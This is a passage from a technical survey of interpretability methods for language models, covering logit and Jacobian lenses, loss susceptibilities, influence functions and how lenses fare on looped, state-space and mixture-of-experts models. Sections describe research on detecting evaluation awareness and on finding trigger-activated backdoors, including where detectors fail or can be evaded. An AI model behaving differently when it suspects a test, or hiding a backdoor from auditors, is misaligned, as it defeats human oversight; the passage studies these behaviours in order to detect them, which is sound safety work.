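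In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for the original Llama and from 23% to 26% for Pythia. Accuracy stayed the same for five models and fell for the other three. The original study tested only Llama and left out a softmax from its score calculation. Correcting this cut the gain on one measure from 23 percentage points to 11.

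Da Silva and colleagues then used the logit lens to see why DoLa failed. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stayed low and then rose at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an earlier one did little to separate them.

Two models can also give similar answers for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* compared eleven models on yes-or-no reading questions. The typical pair had an R² of 0.72 for how strongly the models favoured each answer, but only 0.45 for how much removing each sentence changed that preference. A lens result from an open model is therefore weak evidence about a closed one, even if the two usually give the same answers.

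### Detecting whether a model knows it is being tested

Safety researchers want to use lenses to find things that don't appear in a model's output. One example is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. A detector for this is hard to check, because nobody knows for certain whether a model has recognised a test when its output doesn't mention one.

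In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to write the symbol § in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, though it mostly avoids discussing evaluations in its reasoning. (A model organism is a model trained to have a particular trait so that researchers can study it.) The researchers tested whether several methods could predict the symbol from earlier activations, without giving any of the methods the symbol's meaning.

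They measured success by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the medians over four sets of prompts, just before the model starts reasoning:

| Method | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| J-lens, Anthropic's original readout | 0.531 |
| J-lens, best of 22 readouts | 0.717 |
| Best of ten linear probes | 0.661 |
| Best activation oracle readout | 0.632 |

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The best J-lens readout used an extended word list to compare the probabilities of evaluation-related and deployment-related words. Its lead over the probes is not very convincing, because the researchers chose it as the best of 22 readouts using the same results that show the lead. Its AUC also varied from 0.82 on ordinary user conversations to 0.52, about chance, on one of the evaluation sets.

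Some of the scores may not reflect awareness. In one set of prompts, the first word was either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. The symbol also tracked cues that a prompt was a test question, but not signs that someone was testing the model's intentions. A detector could therefore do well by recognising exam-style formatting, or do badly because it is built to detect a broader concept of evaluation than the model learned.

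Ni and Zou also tried using their readings in debates on factual questions among three copies of a model. The J-lens provided a "latent vote" for each copy alongside its stated answer. After the first round, the most common stated answer was correct more often than the most common latent vote for all four models (76% against 71% for Qwen3.5-4B, for example). So the information the J-lens recovers isn't necessarily more accurate than a model's stated answer.

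### Finding backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) looked for backdoors by comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. One test model mentioned whales in its answers when the prompt contained a particular string.

Their best method takes the weight matrices that write to the residual stream and subtracts the original model's from the fine-tuned model's. It then finds the main directions of the difference by singular value decomposition and decodes them with a lens. The method doesn't need a trigger, because the weight difference already contains what fine-tuning taught the model to write.

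For the whale backdoor, the highest-ranked whale-related word was 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the J-lens and first with the J++-lens. The J++-lens groups similar activations, averages the Jacobians within each group, and weights the groups by how well they reveal known intermediate steps on unrelated tasks. With this lens, the method ranked a word related to the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The ordinary J-lens often ranked the right word higher within single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, which worsened its overall ranking.

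Comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text also ranked a whale word first. On the unmodified backdoors, this comparison worked as well as any method that looked inside the model. Reading the weights was more useful when the backdoor barely affected ordinary outputs. No method worked against every attempt to hide a backdoor.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. These controls exposed a false detection. The methods seemed to detect a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, because they ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" highly. In one version of the experiment, those words ranked just as highly for the control model, so the rankings were evidence that fine-tuning affected refusals, not that a trigger switched them off. Even where the controls support a detection,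 the rankings overstate how well an auditor would do, because the researchers knew which words to look for.

### The way a test model was trained

Results on such test models also depend on how researchers made them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

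The logit lens, the J-lens, activation steering and activation oracles gave very different results depending on the training method. The training method that was easiest to interpret for one quirk was often not the easiest for another, or for the same quirk in a different base model. Many logit-lens scores were no higher than those the researchers got when they looked for the wrong quirk.

Most test models get their quirk through extra fine-tuning after normal training. When Szablewski and colleagues built the quirk into one of the normal post-training stages instead, it was often harder to find. They also trained 96 models to imitate the outputs of models with quirks. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16% of the time in these imitators, compared with 41% in directly trained models. High detection rates on standard test models may therefore be partly due to unnatural training.

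The methods worked best when they could compare the model with a version that lacked the quirk. An auditor looking for a behaviour that emerged during a frontier model's normal training may have no such version.

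## Reading structure from changes in prediction loss

Several of these methods worked best when researchers could compare a model with a version that lacked the behaviour they were looking for. In another line of work, researchers make their own comparison models by slightly changing the weights of the model under study. They measure how the loss on each token responds to these changes, or to small changes in the training data. This differs from a lens, which decodes what the model predicts, and from the belief-state experiments, which look for a geometry derived from theory.

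*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) states a general form of the hypothesis that the loss near a trained network's weights encodes the network's internal structure. If an attention head plays no part in predicting closing brackets, small changes to its weights should hardly affect the loss on those brackets. If two parts work together, a change to one may compensate for a change to the other.

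### From weight changes to a susceptibility

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, took the term "susceptibility" from physics, where it can describe how a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field. Here the network is the material, and a small shift in the training data is the field. For one component, such as an attention head, and one token in its context, the definition has four steps:

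1. Sample weights near the trained weights *w*₀, changing only the component's own. With *L* as the average loss on the training data, the probability of a setting *w* is proportional to exp(−*nβ* *L*(*w*) − (*γ*/2)‖*w* − *w*₀‖²). The number *nβ* controls how strongly the sampling avoids high losses, and *γ* how strongly it stays near *w*₀.
2. For each sampled setting, record how far the average loss has risen, φ(*w*) = *L*(*w*) − *L*(*w*₀).
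3. Shift the data slightly, so that the chosen token counts for a share *h* and everything else for 1 − *h*. This changes which settings have a low loss, and therefore the average of φ.
4. Divide the rate at which that average changes, at *h* = 0, by *nβ*.

Step 3 doesn't require new samples. The shift just makes settings with a high loss on the chosen token less likely, so the answer follows from the samples already drawn:

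χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − *L*)

Here ℓ is the loss on the chosen token, and the covariance is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means.

Suppose a head helps predict repeated phrases, and "Prior Art" has already appeared in the text. In this example, which uses invented numbers, sampling gives three equally likely settings of the head's weights, the first of which is the trained one.

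| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | |
| Loss on "Art" after a second "Prior" | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | −0.020 |
| Loss on "work" after a second "Prior" | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | +0.020 |
| Loss on a comma that the head doesn't affect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | +0.007 |

For "Art", φ is 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and ℓ − *L* is −2.0, −1.7 and −1.4. The deviations from the means are −0.1, 0 and 0.1 for the first and −0.3, 0 and 0.3 for the second. Their products average 0.02, and the minus sign makes the susceptibility −0.02. The direct route gives the same answer. If *nβ* is 30 and "Art" gains a 1% share of the data, setting 3 becomes less likely and the average of φ falls from 0.1 to 0.094. Dividing the change of −0.006 by 30 × 0.01 gives −0.02 again. (In practice, Baker and colleagues take one of the averages over samples in which the whole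 network varies, which this example leaves out.)

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility as the component "expressing" a token, meaning that the component helps predict it, and a positive one as "suppressing" it. But a positive value doesn't always indicate suppression. Susceptibility is zero when a token's loss moves with the average, so the comma's is positive even though the head has no effect on it. A mildly positive value may mean only that the head helps predict this token less than others.

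### Finding a known circuit in a small model

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, such as code, legal opinions and scientific papers, and calculated a susceptibility for each head on each token. They then used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation.

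The first pattern was nearly the same for all heads and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the model's induction circuit from the rest. Some heads in this circuit track the previous token, and others find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, which lets the model continue repeated phrases. The same separation appeared in four separately trained models. Earlier studies had already identified the circuit by other means, so the method passed a test with a known answer.

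The researchers also checked whether susceptibilities merely repeat simpler measurements by comparing them with the loss on each token and with the effect of ablating a head, here by setting its output to zero. The correlations were negligible, though the published ablation comparison covers only two heads and two datasets. Random noise would also be uncorrelated with loss and ablation, so the separation of the induction circuit is better evidence that susceptibilities contain useful information.

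In one legal text, repeated phrases had clearly positive susceptibilities for a second-layer head outside the circuit. If this meant that the head suppresses them, ablating it should have made them easier to predict, but ablation showed no such pattern. As with the comma, the head may contribute less to these tokens than to others.

A covariance can't show that a pattern in the data causes a circuit to form. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes earlier links between data patterns and induction heads, including this one, as "primarily observational". In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested the link by retraining the small model with different loss weights on the tokens most strongly associated with the induction circuit. With zero weight on these tokens, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With four times the usual weight, the heads formed sooner, and models often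 had three instead of one or two.

This confirms that the method picked out training tokens that matter for the circuit. However, a model that isn't trained to predict repeated phrases would probably lack heads for predicting them, and a simple search for repeats might have selected mostly the same tokens.

Wang and Murfet's second experiment is harder to explain that way. They used small transformers that learn to recognise correctly nested brackets from data in which counting the brackets works equally well. They used susceptibilities to identify two kinds of training example, each of which should favour a different method. They then trained 100 models on each version of the data and tested them on sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are incorrectly nested. Models trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy. Adding one kind of example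 lowered this to 0.4%, and adding the other raised it to 50%.

Both shifts went in the intended direction, but the second happened for an unexpected reason. The added examples were meant to make the counting solution more complex, as measured by the local learning coefficient (*nβ* times the average rise in loss as the weights vary). Instead, they made both solutions simpler, especially the nesting solution. Wang and Murfet suggest the change in the data may have been too large for a method based on tiny changes.

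### Clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M

*Towards Spectroscopy* extended the analysis to ordinary language models from the Pythia family. For Pythia-14M, the researchers took 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text, and computed a vector of 32 susceptibilities for each token, one per model component. In theory, two tokens should have similar vectors if they follow their contexts for similar reasons and the model has learned to respond to those reasons.

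To find groups of similar vectors, the researchers linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. They then started from a random token and searched for a set of tokens around it with many links inside the set and few leading out. They scored each set by its conductance, which is roughly the share of its links that leave it. Most early searches landed in a large central mass, which they set aside before continuing. They ended up with 510 clusters.

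The clustering sometimes separates identical tokens by their function. An asterisk falls into one cluster when it means multiplication and another when it marks emphasis in formatted text, and opening and closing quotation marks also fall into separate clusters. Other clusters group different tokens, such as the letters "h", "u" and "y" when they are variables after a multiplication sign. The clusters mostly capture grammar, punctuation and formatting, as one might expect from such a small model.

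Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They also examined 30 random clusters more closely and found that in most, a single theme described over 90% of the examples. But people can often find a theme in a list after the fact, so two comparisons with other methods are stronger evidence.

The first used sparse autoencoders for the larger Pythia-70M. For 259 of the 510 clusters, the researchers found a feature that was unusually active on at least 80% of the sampled tokens, and most of these features were rarely active on tokens from other clusters. So two quite different methods pick up similar patterns. The match is weaker evidence about how the model computes, because a feature for one token would match any cluster made up of that token.

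The second comparison replaced the sampled weights with the trained weights plus random noise, ignoring the loss. This gave 288 clusters instead of 510, and the clusters had less variety among their tokens and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The shape of the loss therefore seems to provide information that random noise doesn't.

The clusters from Pythia-14M also persisted when the researchers recalculated the vectors with larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their conductance stayed well below 1, the approximate value for random sets of tokens. But when the researchers searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358, and most of the patterns had already appeared in the smallest model. Larger models presumably learn more patterns, so the method is probably missing many of them. The researchers suspect that as models grow, sampling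 becomes harder and distances between vectors become noisier.

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues had already clustered tokens by the gradient of their loss, which is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest. They hoped that each cluster would correspond to a separate skill, which they called a quantum. According to *Towards Spectroscopy*, they reported that most of their clusters each involved predicting a single token, with some exceptions such as line breaks in text of limited width. A gradient describes only the exact point where training stopped, while a susceptibility also depends on how the loss varies around that point. Gradient clusters have since served mainly as a starting point for further analysis, as when Marks and colleagues looked in 2025 for the sparse-autoencoder features and circuits behind such clusters.

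### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Influence functions are a close relative with a different goal. They estimate how removing one training example and retraining would change the model's loss on a test example. The standard formula is

influence of *z* on *z*′ = ∇ℓ(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

where the two gradients are for the test example *z*′ and the training example *z*, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The Bayesian version is a special case of a susceptibility. In the toy example, it would replace the rise in average loss with the loss on a test token, so it would relate one prediction to another and not to a part of the model.

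The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, which is rarely true of neural networks. *H* is also far too large to invert for a language model, so researchers approximate it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the results are still useful. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They took test items that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence were of the kind they had removed.

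The best approximation reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives like "The boy hurt himself". A standard keyword search reached 100% on the reflexives but did worse than influence functions in most other cases. For facts, influence functions reached at most 35%.

A low score doesn't always mean the method is wrong. Removing the sentences about certain facts lowered the models' accuracy on those facts by only three or four percentage points, so the models must have learned many of the facts from other text. Many of the highly influential sentences mentioned only half of a fact, such as Paris without France, and these may have contributed to the answer.

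Other recent results are also mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the measured effects of removing or reweighting training examples. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start from a generated text instead. They adjust the weights slightly to make the text more or less likely, then measure which training examples' losses change. They report better results than earlier methods.

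The largest model in this line of susceptibility research is a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers according to human preferences. Such models often favour long or heavily formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) calculated how each training pair affected the losses on different parts of a benchmark, then reweighted the pairs and retrained. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where style pointed to the wrong answer, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where style pointed to the right one. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

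That is a practical success at a useful scale, but it provides little evidence about whether susceptibilities reveal a large model's internal structure. Wang and colleagues measured how benchmark losses responded, not how attention heads did, so their experiment is closer to influence functions than to the work on induction circuits.

### Problems with the sampling

All the susceptibility results depend on sampling weights well. Researchers usually do this with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly takes a small step to reduce the loss and adds random noise. Its settings can affect the results in ways that Baker and colleagues say remain poorly understood. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes choosing the settings mainly by checking plots of the loss during sampling to see whether it rises and then settles around a stable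 level.

The sampling is also expensive, because every component needs its own samples. Baker and colleagues estimated a cost of about $2,000 to analyse all 384 attention heads of Pythia-410M at one point in training, and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. They see no obstacle to analysing models with 10 billion parameters, but *Towards Spectroscopy* notes that nobody has yet demonstrated the method on a frontier model.

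Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, raise a more basic problem with this sampling. They studied the local learning coefficient in Pythia-1B, using a bracket-matching circuit they had already identified through interventions. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the samples close enough to the trained weights to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no effect on the samples, which were little more than random noise around those weights. They didn't test susceptibilities, but those rely on the same kind of sampling. The comparison with random noise in Pythia-14M suggests that the loss does shape the samples in that model, but it doesn't show that the model still behaves normally at those samples.

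When Ji and colleagues restricted the samples to weights that preserved the predictions, the coefficient had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of ablation across the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. The correlation was 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit.

They also tracked a related measure, the curvature of the loss around each component, during training. Its changes had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's own ablation effect. When they replaced that effect with the median across all components, the correlation was still 0.50. Much of the apparent match therefore came from a trend that the whole model shared.

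## Which architectures the methods work on

Most results on lenses come from transformers that run each layer once and add its output to a single residual stream. Newer models may loop their layers, carry a separate memory from token to token, or generate text in an order other than left to right. Whether a lens works on them depends on a few properties of the architecture.

A lens decodes into a vocabulary, so the model must have an output step that scores tokens. The path from the layer being read to that step must also be continuous, so that a small change to the layer's state changes the scores only slightly. The logit lens further requires that a direction mean the same thing at the intermediate layer as at the output. The J-lens can correct for a change of coordinates between the two, but only if the change is similar from prompt to prompt, because it uses one average matrix per layer.

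In the toy model, (−1, 2) was the final state (2, 1) rotated by ninety degrees. If the later layers rotate it back on every prompt, the average Jacobian is that rotation, and the J-lens correctly decodes "trumpet". But if they rotate states clockwise on half the prompts and anticlockwise on the other half, the two rotation matrices cancel in the average. The J-lens then gets a vector of zeros, even though the state affects the output on every prompt.

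| Architecture | Vocabulary readout | Continuous path | Stable coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | Yes | Yes | Depends on what happens between loops |
| State-space model | Yes | Yes, but partly through a separate memory | The memory has its own coordinates |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | Except where the model switches experts | One shared residual stream |
| Changed residual connections | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the model mixes its streams |
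| Diffusion language model | Yes | Only within one denoising step | May vary with the noise level |
| Speech or image input | For text and some audio, but usually not for images | Yes | Depends on the type of input |
| Latent-space predictor | No | Yes, to a predicted vector | No tokens to fix their meaning |

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it predicts a token. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted J-lenses to two of these models and repeated Anthropic's main experiments on them.

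Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer runs. Its training loss included a prediction from the end of every loop. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a core of four layers that ran 16 times in these experiments, and two closing layers. The core receives the opening layers' output again on each pass. Huginn's training loss included only the final prediction. The baseline was Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 separate layers.

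To fit the lenses, the researchers "unrolled" each model, treating every run of a layer as a separate layer. A lens aimed at the final layer didn't work well on either looped model. In Ouro's first three loops, it produced mostly punctuation. So the researchers also fitted lenses that were each aimed at the end of a particular loop or recurrence.

They used the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" to trace Ouro's problem. They picked pairs of layers that both contained "Italy", multiplied the earlier layer's state by the average Jacobian between the two, and checked whether "Italy" was still readable.

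| Path | Distance in layers | Overall match (cosine) | "Italy" still readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to the target | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, from loop 2 to loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The path between Ouro's loops had a better overall match than Qwen's, but it lost the one concept that mattered. Wang and Reid attribute this to the training loss at the end of each loop, which makes the model put its conclusions into the output's coordinates. The next loop then converts them back in a way that no single linear map can capture. If they are right, the plain logit lens should work at the ends of loops, and it did. Its top token at those points matched the model's final one 60% to 92% of the time, depending on the loop. In the middle of a loop, only 1% to 7% of its top tokens were the ones the model went on to write.

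The information about Italy was still present in Ouro. Lenses aimed at the end of the current loop, rather than at the final layer, gave words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" from the second loop on. A researcher using only the final-layer lens could easily have concluded that the early loops contained nothing of interest.

In Huginn, each lens worked only within about two recurrences of its target. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, a lens aimed at the fourth recurrence ranked "Tokyo" first at the second and third recurrences. A lens aimed at the eighth did so at the seventh, and lenses aimed at later recurrences did so later still. The answer could be read at almost every recurrence, but only by using several lenses.

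Huginn seems to keep recomputing its answer from the input, though, rather than storing it in the core all that time. When the researchers stopped feeding the opening layers' output into the core from the eighth recurrence on, the median rank of the answers fell from 11 to 2,749 within one recurrence, and then to about 40,000, no better than chance.

The same limits applied to interventions. In the test where Anthropic swapped one country, month, animal or number for another, swaps in Ouro's last three loops changed the answer to match the swap in 38% of trials. Swaps in the second loop alone did so in 21%, because the later loops partly restored the original answer. In Huginn, swaps in the last group of recurrences worked exactly as often as swaps in the last three groups, while swaps in the second-to-last group almost never worked.

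| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a swapped-in concept (top five) | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Names an injected concept (top one) | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| Changes its answer after a swap | 42% | 38% | 13% |
| Changes its answer to a two-step question | 52% | 29% | 6% |

The first two rows are tests of whether a model can report a concept. In the first, Anthropic's test of naming an item after a swap, Huginn ranked the new word in its top five in 124 of 126 trials. In the second, the researchers added a concept unrelated to the prompt and asked the model what it was thinking of. Huginn ranked none of 97 such concepts in its top 100.

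Huginn's low scores in the last two rows are partly due to its limited ability, since it answered only 28% of the two-step questions correctly before any intervention. Wang and Reid suggest that Ouro could name injected concepts because its training loss covered every loop. But the two looped models also differ in size, design and training recipe, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

### Errors that unrolling can hide

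Wang and Reid found several ways for unrolling to go wrong without an error message:

- Standard recording software attaches to a physical layer, so in a looped model it silently keeps only the last pass.
- Huginn's code runs some recurrences without tracking gradients. With the wrong setting, this applies to all of them, and every Jacobian through the loop is exactly zero.
- Huginn starts its core from random numbers. Unless the researcher fixes the random seed, each run is a slightly different computation, and the lens averages over all of them.
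- Gradient checkpointing, a common way to save memory, runs layers again during the backward pass. This sets off the recorders a second time and upsets their count of the passes.

They guarded against these errors by checking that every recurrence had a nonzero Jacobian, that each pass through a layer gave different activations, and that the unrolled model reproduced the original's logits exactly.

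Even when the code is correct, unevenly spaced lenses can give misleading results. When Wang and Reid had only four lenses for Huginn, the number of readable concepts seemed to grow from one recurrence to the next. After they fitted a lens for every recurrence, the number stayed roughly level until the final layers. The early recurrences had seemed to have fewer readable concepts because they were further from the lens's target.

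Wang and Reid also argue that the J-lens can't detect content that isn't influencing the current next token. This claim seems too strong, because the lens applies the same average matrix to every state, whether or not the model is using that state's content then. For example, Anthropic's lens detected arithmetic in a model that was copying a sentence about a painting.

### Looped models on longer problems

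Looped models can sometimes solve longer problems than those they trained on. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studies how they do this in small models with three layers per loop. In one task, the model is given a starting entity and a list of relations, which it must follow one by one to reach the final entity. The models were trained to predict only the final answer, on inputs of at most 12 tokens.

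One of the two designs adds the input again on every loop and keeps the current entity at the position where it will write the answer. The logit lens recovered the correct entity there at every step, even on inputs of 15 tokens. In the other design, the entity moves along the list of relations as the loops proceed. On 14-step problems, the lens still gave the entities at steps 12 and 13 peak probabilities of at least 0.90.

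The second design also gives an unusually clear example of information that a lens can decode but the model can't use. Liang and colleagues passed a state representing an entity through further loops. The logit lens still identified the entity 96.9% of the time, but the model's score for the next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed direction to the old state raised the score to 0.698. The state had stayed in coordinates that the output step could read but the next step of the calculation couldn't use.

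Sometimes the intermediate answers can't be decoded because the model doesn't need them. In another task, each step multiplies a running total by the next input, adds 1 and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If that number is 50 and the next input is 10, a total of 1 becomes 11, and a total of 6 becomes 61, which also leaves 11. Which total the model had then makes no difference to later steps. On this version of the task, the first design handled longer inputs correctly even though the early totals were hard to decode. This fits the theory of prediction, which lets a model merge pasts that have the same future.

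### State-space and hybrid models

A state-space model replaces attention with a memory of fixed size that it updates at each token. In simplified form,

new memory = *A* × old memory + *B* × input

output = *C* × new memory + *D* × input

In Mamba, the best-known family, these matrices partly depend on the input. Each layer's output still goes into a residual stream, so the usual lenses apply, but they can miss information that stays in the memory (the recurrent state).

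In a second paper, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fitted a J-lens to this memory as well. They used Anthropic's six sets of prompts and scored how highly each lens ranked the known intermediate words, from 0 to 1. These are the results for Mamba-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters:

| Prompts | Residual stream | Memory | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
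| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Translation | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Word associations | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Misspelled words | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

Shuffling the memory's coordinates before decoding lowered its scores to between 0.02 and 0.16, so the gain doesn't just come from having more numbers to decode. In the other three Mamba models, the memory scored higher than the residual stream on four or five of the six sets.

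One prompt was a question about which country borders the state with the Space Needle. At one layer, the memory lens ranked "Seattle" first from the landmark's name to the end of the prompt. The residual lens showed the word for only part of that span. But the question is about Washington State, so "Seattle" may be an association rather than a step in the answer.

The evidence that Mamba-2 uses what the memory lens decodes is weak. When the researchers removed up to ten of the strongest memory directions at each position across the middle layers, the model still answered all 37 questions it had gotten right before. Swapping concepts in both the memory and the residual stream gave the matching answer on only 7 of 90 two-step questions. A stronger edit, which always pushes from the old concept towards the new one, put the new concept in the top five in 333 of 335 naming trials. But on two-step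 questions, it often made the model say the new concept instead of the answer that follows from it. For example, if the edit changes Einstein to Newton and the question asks for the person's first name, the model should say "Isaac", not "Newton".

These experiments also show that a training loss at the end of each loop, as in Ouro, can't be the only way a model gets the ability to name injected concepts. When Wang and Reid injected concepts into the memory, Mamba-3 named 49 of 101, and Nemotron-3.5, which also has attention layers, named 93 of 99. Neither model has Ouro's loops. The comparison with Ouro isn't exact, because the concepts went into the memory and not the residual stream.

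Nemotron, which combines Mamba-2, attention and mixture-of-experts layers, is the hardest test of the residual J-lens in this study. The J-lens beat the logit lens on only one of the six sets of prompts, and the experiment can't show which type of layer is responsible.

But the J-lens can work on a model that combines attention with a fixed-size memory. Qwen3.6-27B, the "standard" baseline in the looped study and the model in Nanda's replication, is such a hybrid. According to *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF*, a copy of the model's documentation, three out of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention with a fixed-size memory. Both studies decoded only the residual stream, so they may have missed some of what the model was carrying forward.

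Results were also mixed on Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary transformer that Wang and Reid used as a control. The J-lens beat the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets, but in a separate test, swaps using J-lens directions produced the requested answer on only 3 of 80 two-step questions.

Some problems depend more on the individual model than on its architecture. One coordinate of Mamba-2's residual stream is typically 128 times as large as the median coordinate, and removing it across the middle layers left none of the 37 answers correct. Mamba-3 has a similar coordinate, but Mamba-1 doesn't. Huge coordinates also cause trouble in ordinary transformers. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the version of the lens that kept predicting commas and spaces relied on two of GPT-2's known outlier coordinates.

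### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feedforward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring few run. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) note in *The Expert Strikes Back* that direct attribution still works because the experts' weighted outputs go into the residual stream as usual.

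Derivatives are less straightforward in mixture-of-experts models. Each expert is either selected or not, so a tiny change to the state usually leaves the selection the same, and the Jacobian is calculated with the selection held fixed. A larger change, such as swapping one concept for another, may cause different experts to be selected, with effects that the lens did not include.

In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to DeepSeekMoE, which picks 6 of 64 experts per token and also has shared experts that always run. They decoded the residual stream plus the output of the highest-weighted expert, and compared this with the stream plus the outputs of all six. The top tokens were nearly the same, and the cosine similarity between the two states was as high as 0.95 in some layers. Some of that similarity comes from the residual stream, which both states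 include. If the stream is much larger than the experts' outputs, the two states will be close whatever the other five experts add. Better evidence is that running only one expert raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by just 5%.

That experiment shows that the logit lens gives sensible results on a mixture-of-experts model, but not whether it works as well there as on a comparable model without experts. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* is a J-lens for a much larger model, with about 950 billion parameters and 256 routed experts per layer. Two versions of the lens, each fitted on half of the prompts, had a median similarity of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. So 250 prompts were enough for a stable fit, but a stable lens can still give consistently wrong readings of what a state contains.

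Probes give some reason for optimism. Herbst and colleagues tested 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code. In mixture-of-experts models, a single unit was often enough to identify a concept, while ordinary models needed more. But they used the best expert for each concept, which gave models with many experts more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it.

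### Changed residual connections

The logit lens and direct attribution both assume that each layer simply adds to the stream. Some designs mix the stream with learned weights at each layer, or keep several streams and exchange information between them. In general form,

new state = *M* × old state + layer output

In an ordinary transformer, *M* is the identity matrix. In the toy example, the last layer contributed 1.5 to the score of "trumpet". If one more layer followed and its *M* halved the stream, that contribution would shrink to 0.75, and direct attribution would have to include that factor of 0.5. With several streams, the logit lens must also combine them as the model does before its output step, because the unembedding matrix takes the combined state as its input.

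The J-lens includes this mixing because the derivatives pass through *M*. But if *M* varies a lot from prompt to prompt, the derivatives may cancel when averaged, as with the opposite rotations. How serious this is depends on the trained model. A good test would compare the lenses on two models of the same size, trained on the same data, but with different residual connections.

### Diffusion language models

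Discrete diffusion language models start from masked or scrambled text and refine the whole passage over many steps. Within a step, a transformer turns its final states into token probabilities, so the logit lens can decode earlier layers. Between steps, the model usually selects specific tokens. A tiny change to a state usually leaves those tokens the same, so the derivative can't measure its effect on later steps. A J-lens would work only within one step, or would need another way to measure later effects. Nobody seems to have published a J-lens for a diffusion model yet.

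*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applies the logit lens at every layer and denoising step, and measures how often the decoded token matches the one in the finished text. For DREAM-7B, the test covered 100 samples with 64 steps each. Agreement rose gradually through the layers and steps in the small models MDLM and SEDD, but rose sharply at particular layers in the larger DREAM and LLaDA.

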